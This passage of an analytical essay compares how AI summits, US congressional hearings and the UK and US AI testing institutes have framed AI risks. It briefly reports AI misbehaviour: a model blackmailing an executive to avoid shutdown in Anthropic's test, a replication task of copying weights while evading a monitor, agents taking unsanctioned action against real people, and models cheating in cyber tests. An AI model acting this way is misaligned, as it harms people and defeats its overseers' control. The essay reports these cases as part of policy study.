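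The United States signed the Indian declaration, although the same administration had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. Both texts emphasised inclusion and wide access, so a general dislike of that framing cannot explain the refusal. According to Vikaspedia, the Indian declaration stresses respect for national sovereignty, which would have suited a government wary of multilateral rules. Washington may also have wanted good relations with India. Either way, a government's signature is poor evidence of how it sees the risks.

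If summit agendas had followed the technology, the dangers of advanced models should have taken up more of the programme as those models improved. CSIS judged that both the capabilities and the risks of frontier models had increased enormously between Bletchley and Paris, yet the official treatment of those risks shrank. Political choices must therefore explain much of the change.

The summits' themes and subjects changed together, but the records do not show whether the theme caused the change in subjects or announced a decision already made. The host governments' differing interests could also explain the change. Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation, whereas France and India wanted investment and a larger role for themselves. Each government chose its theme and guests at about the same time. Elections had also changed the leadership in London and Washington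 by the Paris meeting.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summits also produced a series of scientific reports, which kept the same chair and sponsor as the hosts changed. At Bletchley, governments supported a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who later chaired a working group for the EU's code of practice. It was meant to summarise evidence about the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them, without recommending particular policies. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

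The British government's AI institute provided the secretariat. About 75 experts contributed to the interim version, 96 to the first full report and more than 100 to the second. They included an advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments and by international organisations such as the EU and the UN. The panel commented on drafts, but the independent writers under Bengio had the final say. Most of the leading contributors were computer scientists, and some were economists or other social scientists.

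All three editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks here are wider effects on society and the economy, a broader category than the one in the EU AI Act. The number of sections on each category roughly shows how much space it received, although the sections differ in length.

| Category | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4: fake content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers | 4: the same subjects | 4: the same subjects, with more on crime |
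| Malfunctions | 3: unreliable products, bias, loss of control | 3: the same subjects | 2: reliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | 6: jobs, global divide, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | 6: the same subjects | 2: jobs, human autonomy |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 8 |

In February 2026 India broadened the summit's agenda by making access and energy efficiency official themes, while Bengio's team dropped the separate sections on the global divide and the environment from its report. The team had decided to concentrate on emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement bodies with a wider remit, such as the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The British hosts had made a similar argument in 2023 for leaving bias and jobs to others.

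The report's narrower scope counts against the idea that a host's theme determines what experts study. The mandate from Bletchley and the interests of the report's expert network seem to have mattered more. There are also practical reasons for the change, because a smaller set of topics is easier to keep up to date, and a UN panel with a broader remit has been created since Bengio's team began.

Every edition covers only general-purpose AI. Many systems that already affect people's lives are built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants, recognising faces or predicting where crimes will occur. Examples include the Dutch algorithm that flagged suspected benefit fraud and many of the targeting systems under discussion in Geneva. Such tools may use simple statistics and have no ability that a frontier evaluation would detect. Even a very small model can make unfair loan decisions when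 postcode stands in for ethnic origin.

The restriction was reasonable because general-purpose models were changing fastest and their abilities were least understood, whereas researchers had studied bias in specialised systems for years. A report on all of AI might also have been too long to finish before each summit. But governments that rely on the published report as their main scientific summary will learn little about loan profiling, biometric surveillance or predictive policing, three of the four practices in the 2023 letter.

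### The Manchester Compact

Switzerland is due to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. Britain, which will chair the G20 group of major economies that year, has proposed a separate AI agreement through it. Stanciuc reported in September that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted Britain to act as an honest broker (*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations should unite behind one principle, that humans must always retain control over AI systems (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

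EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" that would call for AI systems that people can intervene in, incident reporting by developers and independent safety checks. Loss of control, which had one roundtable at Bletchley and no mention in the Paris statement, is now the main subject of a proposal to heads of government.

Recent events may explain why control was the chosen subject. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported Burnham's statement that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. It also reported a warning from the AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The institute's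 expertise in testing models may have contributed to the choice, but the attack alone gave the government enough reason to make it.

The choice of forum will also affect who takes part. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Russia is a member, although it signed none of the summit texts before New Delhi and has resisted a treaty in the weapons talks. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which signed at Bletchley, would be represented only through the African Union. Trade unions may be better represented, because the G20 has recognised groups for labour, civil society and business, although its leaders need not follow their advice.

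Britain's own AI rules depend on the outcome. Twycross wrote in July 2025 that the government clearly aimed to introduce AI legislation. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that by December 2026 the government planned to seek international agreement before legislating.

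## Did the US Congress hear different people under different frames?

Each AI summit had one official theme at a time. The US Congress has dozens of committees and subcommittees, and two of them can treat AI as different kinds of problem on the same day. This makes it easier to see whether frames and witnesses change together in Congress than in Geneva or Brussels. However, the majority party's chair picks both a hearing's title and most of its witnesses. The minority usually invites at least one.

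### Six hearings on "Oversight of AI"

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats had the majority. Twenty-one witnesses testified over 15 hours about rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach sorted passages of a few lines each into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated.

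One idea was that AI will bring tremendous benefits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company hoped to help cure cancer and address climate change, but that its systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat. Another idea was that AI is inevitable. An executive from the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Blumenthal said of proposals to pause development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The last idea, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies are building technology that carries American values and that regulation should not hold them back in competition with China.

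Leach also writes that industry representatives made up ten of the sixteen participants. But the study's appendix lists 21 people, and no combination of whole hearings adds up to sixteen. Sorting those people by the appendix's own labels gives a different breakdown.

| Label in the appendix | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Mixed or former ties to the technology industry | 5 |
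| Other academics | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Industry supplied 38% of the witnesses on a narrow count and 62% on a broad one. The broad count groups Altman with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed a public letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems. It also includes two witnesses from the hearing on insiders' perspectives, whom Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists as former employees of Google and OpenAI. Even the narrow count is mixed, since two of its eight witnesses ran companies that sell deepfake detection tools. No witness in the appendix has a current civil society label. Nobody testified as a person harmed by an AI system, unless one counts publishers and broadcasters whose work AI companies had used.

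Leach's critical position affects the coding more than the counting. Leach argues that AI models copy and predict without learning, and set out to find existing visions of technological progress and "industry-dominated framings of the public interest". A search with that aim can show that such framings occurred but not how common they were relative to others, and Leach gives no frequencies. Leach attributes no quotations to the hearings on journalism or insiders' perspectives, where eight of the 21 witnesses spoke.

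These gaps weaken Leach's conclusion that talk of future benefits pushed present harms aside. Two of the six hearings were about harms to journalism and elections. Blumenthal opened the series by playing a clone of his own voice reading a warning written by ChatGPT about the exploitation of personal data, disinformation and biased algorithms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The quotations better support the narrower finding that senators critical of the industry still adopted some of its assumptions. Critics outside Congress did too. Stuart Russell, who had also signed the pause letter, estimated the value of AI that could match human abilities at $14 quadrillion or more.

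### Five sessions under four frames

The table below compares five sessions outside that series. It counts think tanks as academia and professional associations as civil society. Congress held many other sessions on AI in these years, so the table can show contrasts between sessions but not the typical balance of witnesses.

| Session | Frame | Industry | Academia | Civil society | Affected people | Main harms discussed |
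|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, September 2023 | National security | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Engineered pandemics, cheap armed drones, forged media |
| House committee on China, June 2025 | National security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Chip smuggling, Chinese AI models, loss of control |
| Senate AI Insight Forum, December 2023 | Existential risk | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 | Loss of control, biological and nuclear weapons, deepfakes |
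| Senate Judiciary subcommittee, September 2025 | Consumer and child safety | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Suicide, self-harm, sexual messages to children |
| Senate Homeland Security Committee, November 2023 | Human rights and ethics | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Unjust decisions, surveillance, false arrests, inequality |

None of the 31 witnesses was a serving official, although several had held government posts. All three affected people spoke at the session on chatbots and children. The frame did not determine the number of industry witnesses, since one of the two national security sessions had one and the other had none.

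### Two hearings in the same room

The two Homeland Security hearings are the clearest comparison. A subcommittee held the first on 19 September 2023, and the full committee held the second 50 days later in the same room. Each had three witnesses from universities or think tanks. The witness lists are identical by category, but the witnesses at one hearing had very different careers from those at the other.

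According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the official record of the September hearing, all three witnesses had worked in national security. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had directed strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had served on the National Security Council staff. Dewey Murdick, who ran a security research centre at Georgetown University, had been a senior scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. The committee's *The Philosophy of AI* (2023) lists the November witnesses as Daron Acemoglu, an economist; Margaret Hu, a law professor; and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher who studies the ethics of AI.

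Allen said technology had put dangerous abilities within reach of small groups. In 2016 the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month of the battle for Mosul, with drones that typically cost $650. He said the cost of modifying viruses and forging video had also fallen sharply. Alstott said AI could already help people plan a biological attack, and that without safeguards a lone person might eventually be able to start a pandemic.

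In November, the committee's chair, Gary Peters, began with risks to "our democracy, civil liberties, and even our human agency" (Peters, 2023, *Chairman Peters Opening Statement*). Vallor (2023), in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, listed harms from systems already used for hiring, policing, bail, hospital triage and detecting benefit fraud. The harms included false arrests, lost jobs and the separation of children from innocent families. Murdick had warned at the earlier hearing that criminals would use AI to evade the police, whereas Vallor was concerned about people the police arrested because of a faulty system.

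The witnesses also disagreed about whether more research was needed. Alstott said that the sciences of explaining AI behaviour and testing for dangerous abilities were still in their infancy. Vallor told the committee that AI's harms were "not a scientific problem", because researchers had studied them for a decade and had built tools to audit systems and reduce the harm. She said governments had failed to require anyone to use these tools. She added that several companies had cut their ethics teams and then sought public and charitable money to study the distant risks of more powerful models. She saw the companies' talk of existential risk partly as a way to avoid accountability, but blamed legislators for giving them poor incentives.

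The proposed remedies matched these diagnoses. Alstott wanted companies to report any computing cluster with more than 10,000 advanced chips, and independent assessors to examine the most powerful models before, during and after training. He also described a RAND experiment that compared how well teams with and without AI could plan a biological attack. RAND reported in January 2024 that the models of the time had made no statistically significant difference. This result supported Murdick, who had told the senators that the information needed for such attacks was already easy to find and that screening orders for synthetic DNA was probably more urgent. It is weak evidence about the far more capable models that followed.

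The RAND experiment is a clear example of a profession supplying a measure that fits its frame. Murdick and Alstott shared a frame but still disagreed. Both hearings also went beyond their subjects. Murdick asked for reports of AI harms and for common ground between people worried about present and future dangers, and Acemoglu (2023), in *The Philosophy of AI*, listed national security among the things AI put at risk.

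Some differences between the hearings have nothing to do with framing. The subcommittee's full name included "Emerging Threats", so its mandate already leaned towards security. Its chair, Maggie Hassan, was also working on a proposal to support AI that criminals could not easily abuse. She said Congress had paid less attention to catastrophic risks than to other dangers to public safety, and she chose the subject partly to correct that. The comparison is good evidence that frame, expertise and proposed measures change together, but it cannot show that a hearing's title caused the other differences.

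### Two forums on one day

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader in 2023, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI, so he and three colleagues from both parties held nine private "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. The last two took place on 6 December, one on "doomsday scenarios" and the other on national security. They had the same hosts and format but no speakers in common.

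*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists 17 speakers at the doomsday forum. They included Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, OpenAI's head of preparedness, Bengio, Russell, investors and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The national security forum had 21 speakers. About half came from companies, including the defence contractors Palantir and Anduril, or their trade associations. The only civil society speakers were two civil liberties lawyers and one union president. The two forums thus brought in different industries as well as different experts.

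In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) asked the doomsday forum to discuss risks "in concrete and sober terms". He then asked each speaker to give, in 30 seconds or less, a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)", their estimates of the probability that AI would end in catastrophe and the probability that it would turn out well. Malo Bourgon, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk, gave a figure in the double digits but thought exact numbers were of little use. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI systems.

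Russell rejected the question because the outcome, unlike the weather, depended on what people decided to do. He noticed that the people who put the risk at zero were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank sceptical of such fears, compared the risk to other unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator. These numbers were a weak measure because nobody could check them against past cases, and two speakers could give the same figure for different reasons. In the opening section's border example, an existential risk frame was assumed to lead officials to ask for test results, but here it produced a survey of opinions.

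Present harms still came up under this frame. Okezue Bell, who led a youth organisation called Fidutam, argued that discrimination and disinformation could grow into much larger dangers if nobody dealt with them. Akin Gump's *"Group of Four" Senators Convene AI Forums*, a law firm's summary, reports that Schumer also asked whether AI with general human abilities should be the main concern at all.

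At the national security forum, Schumer mentioned China or the Chinese government eight times in about 450 words. Companies asked the government to make "big bets" on AI, and the union president, Matthew Biggs, replied that billions of dollars of public money needed strict oversight. The American Civil Liberties Union warned in writing that Congress might adopt robust safeguards for most agencies but exempt the military and intelligence services. According to Miller, speakers spent little time on the risks of buying more military AI. Biggs and the two lawyers could raise these risks, but the other speakers mostly discussed how to expand the use of military AI.

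The four hosts, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap in May 2024 that lists the doomsday forum under the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The private format was still drawing criticism in 2026, when Hickok and Rotenberg called it a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. The organisers published each speaker's written statement, but outsiders could not hear how senators questioned the speakers.

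### Parents as witnesses

On 16 September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on the harm chatbots do to children. It was the first major congressional hearing on the subject, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Transcript*. Two of the parents who testified, Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine, had each lost a teenage son to suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. A third, who used the name Jane Doe, had a son in residential treatment. All three had sued the companies involved.

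Their evidence was individual cases. Garcia attached sexual messages that chatbots had sent her son, and said the company called his last messages a trade secret. Doe said the company had invoked a contract capping its liability at $100, which her son had supposedly accepted at 15. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the two mothers' statements and attachments take up about 550 pages, while those of the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media, a children's media charity, take up 27 and 16.

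*Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025), the psychologists' statement, summarised what researchers knew about young people's use of chatbots. Torney (2025) spoke for Common Sense Media, which rates digital products for families, in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*. Cases like those of the three parents can establish that a harm happens and how, but measuring how often it happens among all the teenagers who use chatbots would require data that the companies hold. Hawley said he had invited companies, including Meta's chief executive, but that none had come.

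Unlike in the border example, no supplier, standards engineer or testing laboratory gave evidence. The engineers' absence may be due to American law as much as to the choice of witnesses. In the United States, injured customers often enforce product safety by suing, so they are natural witnesses. Senator Dick Durbin proposed a federal right to sue AI companies for harm, an individual remedy that the AI Act lacks. Doe also asked for safety tests and independent certification before release, similar to the EU's checks before sale.

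Six weeks after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. The parents' testimony may have added force to a decision that the senators had largely made, since news reports and lawsuits about minors' use of AI companions had already appeared.

### Loss of control at a hearing about China

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* on 25 June 2025. In the transcript, the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, describes "a new Cold War" and asks for strict controls on chip exports. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defence think tank, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

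Beall argued that the United States was in two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He described the second as "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether models could escape human control or serve as weapons, and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed close. Clark described an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model access to emails at a fictional company. The emails implied that an executive who was having an affair would soon shut the model down. In some versions the model tried to blackmail him, and models from every major laboratory behaved similarly. Clark stressed that Anthropic had set up an extreme situation and had not yet seen such behaviour outside tests.

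Members of both parties took up the point. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked whether the blackmail should worry him. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and proposed that no company, American or Chinese, should release human-level AI until it was known to be safe. He also showed a chatbot's approving reply to a teenager who talked about getting rid of his parents. Shontel Brown asked about jobs. So a committee created to study competition with China heard about extinction, child safety and unemployment in one morning.

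The frame had more effect on what these concerns were used to support. Clark said of loss of control, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China," and his first recommendation was tighter export controls. Krishnamoorthi's staff had asked Anthropic's model and the Chinese model DeepSeek to write a blog post promoting eating disorders. Anthropic's model refused and DeepSeek complied, which became an argument for keeping Chinese models out of the US government. When a member described China as seeking to "weaponize" American technology, Beall thanked her for not saying "misuse". Witnesses with wider concerns stated them in terms the forum could act on, as Tegmark had when he asked the European Parliament to change a product rule.

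Under this frame, safety also became a possible handicap. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suggested that safety and speed conflicted. Clark replied that seat belts and airbags had enlarged the market for cars, while Mahnken agreed that too much attention to safety could slow the country down. No one's argument centered on surveillance or discrimination by American agencies. Krishnamoorthi raised surveillance of the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, by Chinese companies.

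Another exchange shows the limits of the argument from rivalry with China. Darin LaHood asked about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which its supporters defended as a way to stay ahead of China. Clark preferred a federal framework but wanted states to remain free to act until one existed. Six days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

### From licences to rivalry

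In 2023 senators discussed licences for powerful AI as an ordinary policy option. At the first "Oversight of AI" hearing, in May, Altman proposed a new agency to license the most capable systems. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that included a licensing body, and Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a hearing that month lists the merits of licensing first among its main topics. At the Homeland Security hearing a week later, Alstott also used the image of the genie, but he argued that officials should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model because nobody could recall it once it had spread.

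In May 2025 Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The hearing was called "Winning the AI Race", and all four witnesses came from technology companies. Because Altman had testified to the Senate under both frames, the choice of witnesses cannot explain his change of position. The hearing's title may have encouraged the new answer, but OpenAI also had far more to lose from a licensing rule than two years earlier.

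Republicans had also gained control of both chambers and the White House, and in January 2025 DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled leading American ones. The concern with China predated these events. Leach found it in hearings under a Democratic majority, and Schumer had made it the theme of his national security forum in 2023. It grew from one of several subjects into the reason many members gave for opposing new rules.

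On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and people who used AI in large companies. Despite a title that suggested another discussion of national strength, the roundtable soon turned to what might go wrong, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report on the Democratic member's website.

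Eli Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the race might be leading the country to engineer its own destruction. Robert Atkinson, the founder of the think tank where Omaar worked, replied that he did not think AI would kill everyone but that the government should fund serious safety research. Beall, who had attended the June 2025 hearing, again warned about losing a competitive advantage. Other members asked about sexual deepfakes, federal workers who gave sensitive data to chatbots, energy use, and military AI that might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds.

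Anthropic had recently limited access to a model called Mythos because it could break into computer systems, and many members mentioned it. The restriction probably did more than the title to set the tone. It also helps explain why a national security discussion could turn into one about human survival, since the same model was both a potential weapon for an enemy and a system its own makers considered dangerous.

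### Late 2026

In September 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told PBS that the US could strengthen AI safety without losing to China. PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) linked the interview to safety researchers' resignations from AI companies and calls within the industry for more oversight. Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the planned speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by AI agents at the software platform Hugging Face. All three were associated with concern about extreme risks, a narrower range of speakers than at Schumer's doomsday forum, which had included sceptics and investors.

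Two weeks later, Hawley chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing, the third in this comparison, on attacks by "rogue" AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves and exceed their instructions. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* describes a panel of AI researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts. In 2023 the committee had heard security specialists and scholars of law and ethics at separate hearings, but this panel included both. The witnesses discussed how to protect government computers and whether developers should pay for the damage their agents cause.

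Hawley used the session to promote a bill that would make companies liable for such attacks. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes this position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. He had drawn a similar conclusion from the chatbot hearing a year earlier, saying that companies would not change until they had to face a jury. Hawley chaired both hearings and favored the same remedy, although the harms, frames and committees were different. This counts against the idea that the frame determines the remedy, at least when a chair already has one in mind.

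Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. Hickok and Rotenberg noted that more than half of voters said in exit polls that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Wheatley (2026), in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, reported that members of both parties had formed a group to work on safety laws. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that Senate Democrats were also debating whether to create a select committee, a temporary body with its own mandate. Such a committee could bring together subjects that now fall to the Judiciary, Homeland Security and Commerce committees, but whoever wrote its mandate would decide which of them to leave out.

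The old majority controlled the agenda until January. On 1 December a House Science subcommittee scheduled a hearing on how AI was improving American lives (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). Three days later the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) described the incoming majority's argument that the speed of AI development demanded action.

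## When an institute changed its frame, did its tests change?

Government institutes that test AI models are a closer comparison than congressional hearings, because they keep much of their method when a minister gives them a new purpose. Two of them, both announced around the time of the Bletchley summit, changed their names in 2025. In February the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping its initials (AISI), its chair and its testing software. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee.

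### What the ministers announced

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government said it made the change to protect citizens from crime and hostile use of AI, and because it expected greater public confidence to increase AI adoption and help the economy grow.

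Kyle also promised that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated the explanation of the name in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. A government statement to Parliament that day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Loss of control therefore stayed in the remit, although the press release had not mentioned it.

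The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from researchers, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had also questioned Britain's reasons for not signing in Paris. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* focused on AISI's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. AI Now saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI, and warned that weaknesses in the models would create security risks in those uses.

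The American announcement put more weight on industry. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department made CAISI the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation. The list of CAISI's duties does not mention discrimination or loss of human control.

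Observers disagreed about how much the renaming mattered. Nextgov, in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), expected work on guidance and safety testing to continue. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, expected the same in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, argued that the government had shifted its priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

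### What AISI published before and after

AISI's blog lists 25 posts from February 2024 until the renaming and 72 from then until late October 2026. The table gives a rough count by main subject, judged from titles and summaries.

| Main subject | Before the renaming | After |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, alignment and control | 2 | 18 |
| Cyberattack and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Chemistry, biology and scientific assistance | 1 | 2 |
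| Safeguards and model security | 1 | 6 |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Several subjects, methods, tools, partnerships and news | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Some placements are debatable. AISI itself groups cyber and autonomous systems under one heading, and a post on models that cheat in cyber tests could go in either row. Posts also differ greatly in size, and many research papers have no post. The low figure for chemistry and biology partly reflects secrecy. In *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025), AISI named this work as a priority but declined to describe it.

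Only seven of the earlier posts have a single subject, so the shares in that column mean little. The institute's broader tests are a better guide to its work under the old name. In May 2024 it reported results on cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and on safeguards, and it kept testing all of them after February 2025. In late February AISI described its evaluations in nearly the same terms.

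The clearest addition is crime. The government announced a criminal misuse team together with the new name, and AISI went on to publish work on future crimes, child sexual abuse material and fraud. As the theory predicts, the frame changed, then the organisation, then the output, though the government made the first two decisions together.

The subject that grew most was autonomy, alignment and control, which a security frame alone would not predict. It accounts for 18 of the 46 later posts with a single subject. One is RepliBench, which tests whether a model could copy itself across computers. AISI published it about two months after the renaming, so the work had almost certainly begun under the old name. Other posts responded to events. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and later examined why one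 of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had done so.

### Did work on bias end?

The UK's AI Safety Institute included bias in its original plan. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, from November 2023, listed risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. But the institute's central purpose was already different. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described its mission as being to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances.

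According to techUK (2024), AISI's first tests covered misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards. In *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the societal work. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) included an early demonstration of bias in image generators. In the following year, no institute post had bias or discrimination as its stated subject.

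The renaming therefore ended a commitment that had produced little published work. This makes Kyle's two statements, that the institute would not focus on bias and that its work would not change, easier to reconcile than critics suggested. The British case is also only weak evidence that a new frame removes old research, since most of the narrowing happened while the institute still had "safety" in its name.

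AISI continued to study AI's effects on society under the new frame. It studied how chatbots inform or mislead voters, how they persuade people, whether they flatter users, and how much they raise productivity at work. Its 2023 remit had included both bias and misinformation. After the renaming, AISI studied misinformation, which can be presented as a threat to elections, but not bias. By 2026 it listed "Human Influence" and "Societal Resilience" among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy.

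### The American record

CAISI's purpose changed more than AISI's, and their joint tests show one effect. In November and December 2024, the two institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. The subject would have suited the old institute as well, but Lutnick added comparing rival countries' models to CAISI's duties.

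In September 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Besides performance and security, it measured how often their answers repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. This tested for a kind of political bias, and the department could justify it as a defence against foreign influence. The frame seems to have determined which biases CAISI tested for, even though much the same technique works for any slant.

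Three joint tests and one Chinese case are too few to measure how CAISI divided its effort. The old institute also had little time to build a record before the 2024 election brought in a new administration.

### Why some risks become tests

A common explanation for the gap is technical. To test whether a model can exploit a software flaw, an evaluator can hide a short string of text behind a known flaw on an isolated computer. If the model returns the string, it has succeeded. The evaluator can repeat the task 100 times, report a success rate and add harder tasks. AISI had more than 80 automated cyber evaluations by May 2025. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, AISI could say that models had gone from apprentice-level tasks in 2023 to tasks that usually need ten years' experience. Ministers can follow a scale like that without knowing how the tests work.

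Even these results depend on choices. AISI found that when evaluators let an agent use more computing power, its measured ability rises.

Discrimination is harder to measure with a single number because it depends on how people use the system. Suppose a model scores job applications from two equally qualified groups. In each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but one group averages 60 points and the other 58. An employer who interviews everyone above 50 will invite about 84% of the first group and 79% of the second, so applicants in the second group are 94% as likely to be invited. An employer who sets the threshold at 80 will invite 2.3% and 1.4%, so applicants in the second group are only 61% as likely to be invited. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. The same model would pass that test at the first employer and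 fail it at the second, so an evaluator can't predict the result without knowing the employer's threshold.

The technical explanation has a weakness, however, because loss of control is not a yes-or-no task either. AISI's researchers made it testable by dividing it into smaller abilities and building tasks for each, with simulated websites and networks. In one of the replication benchmark's 50 tasks, a model must copy out a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, while completing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by a second model. For crime, AISI wrote requests for help with offences such as embezzlement, and another model graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute admitted that these tests covered only text and single exchanges.

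Researchers could study hiring in the same way, with simulated employers, several thresholds and matched applications. AISI's studies of persuasion and voting show that it can also run large experiments with human participants. Technical difficulty may explain why cyber tests came early, but it cannot fully explain why discrimination is absent from AISI's tests, because AISI invested for years in another difficult subject.

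### Benchmarks and the regulators' lists

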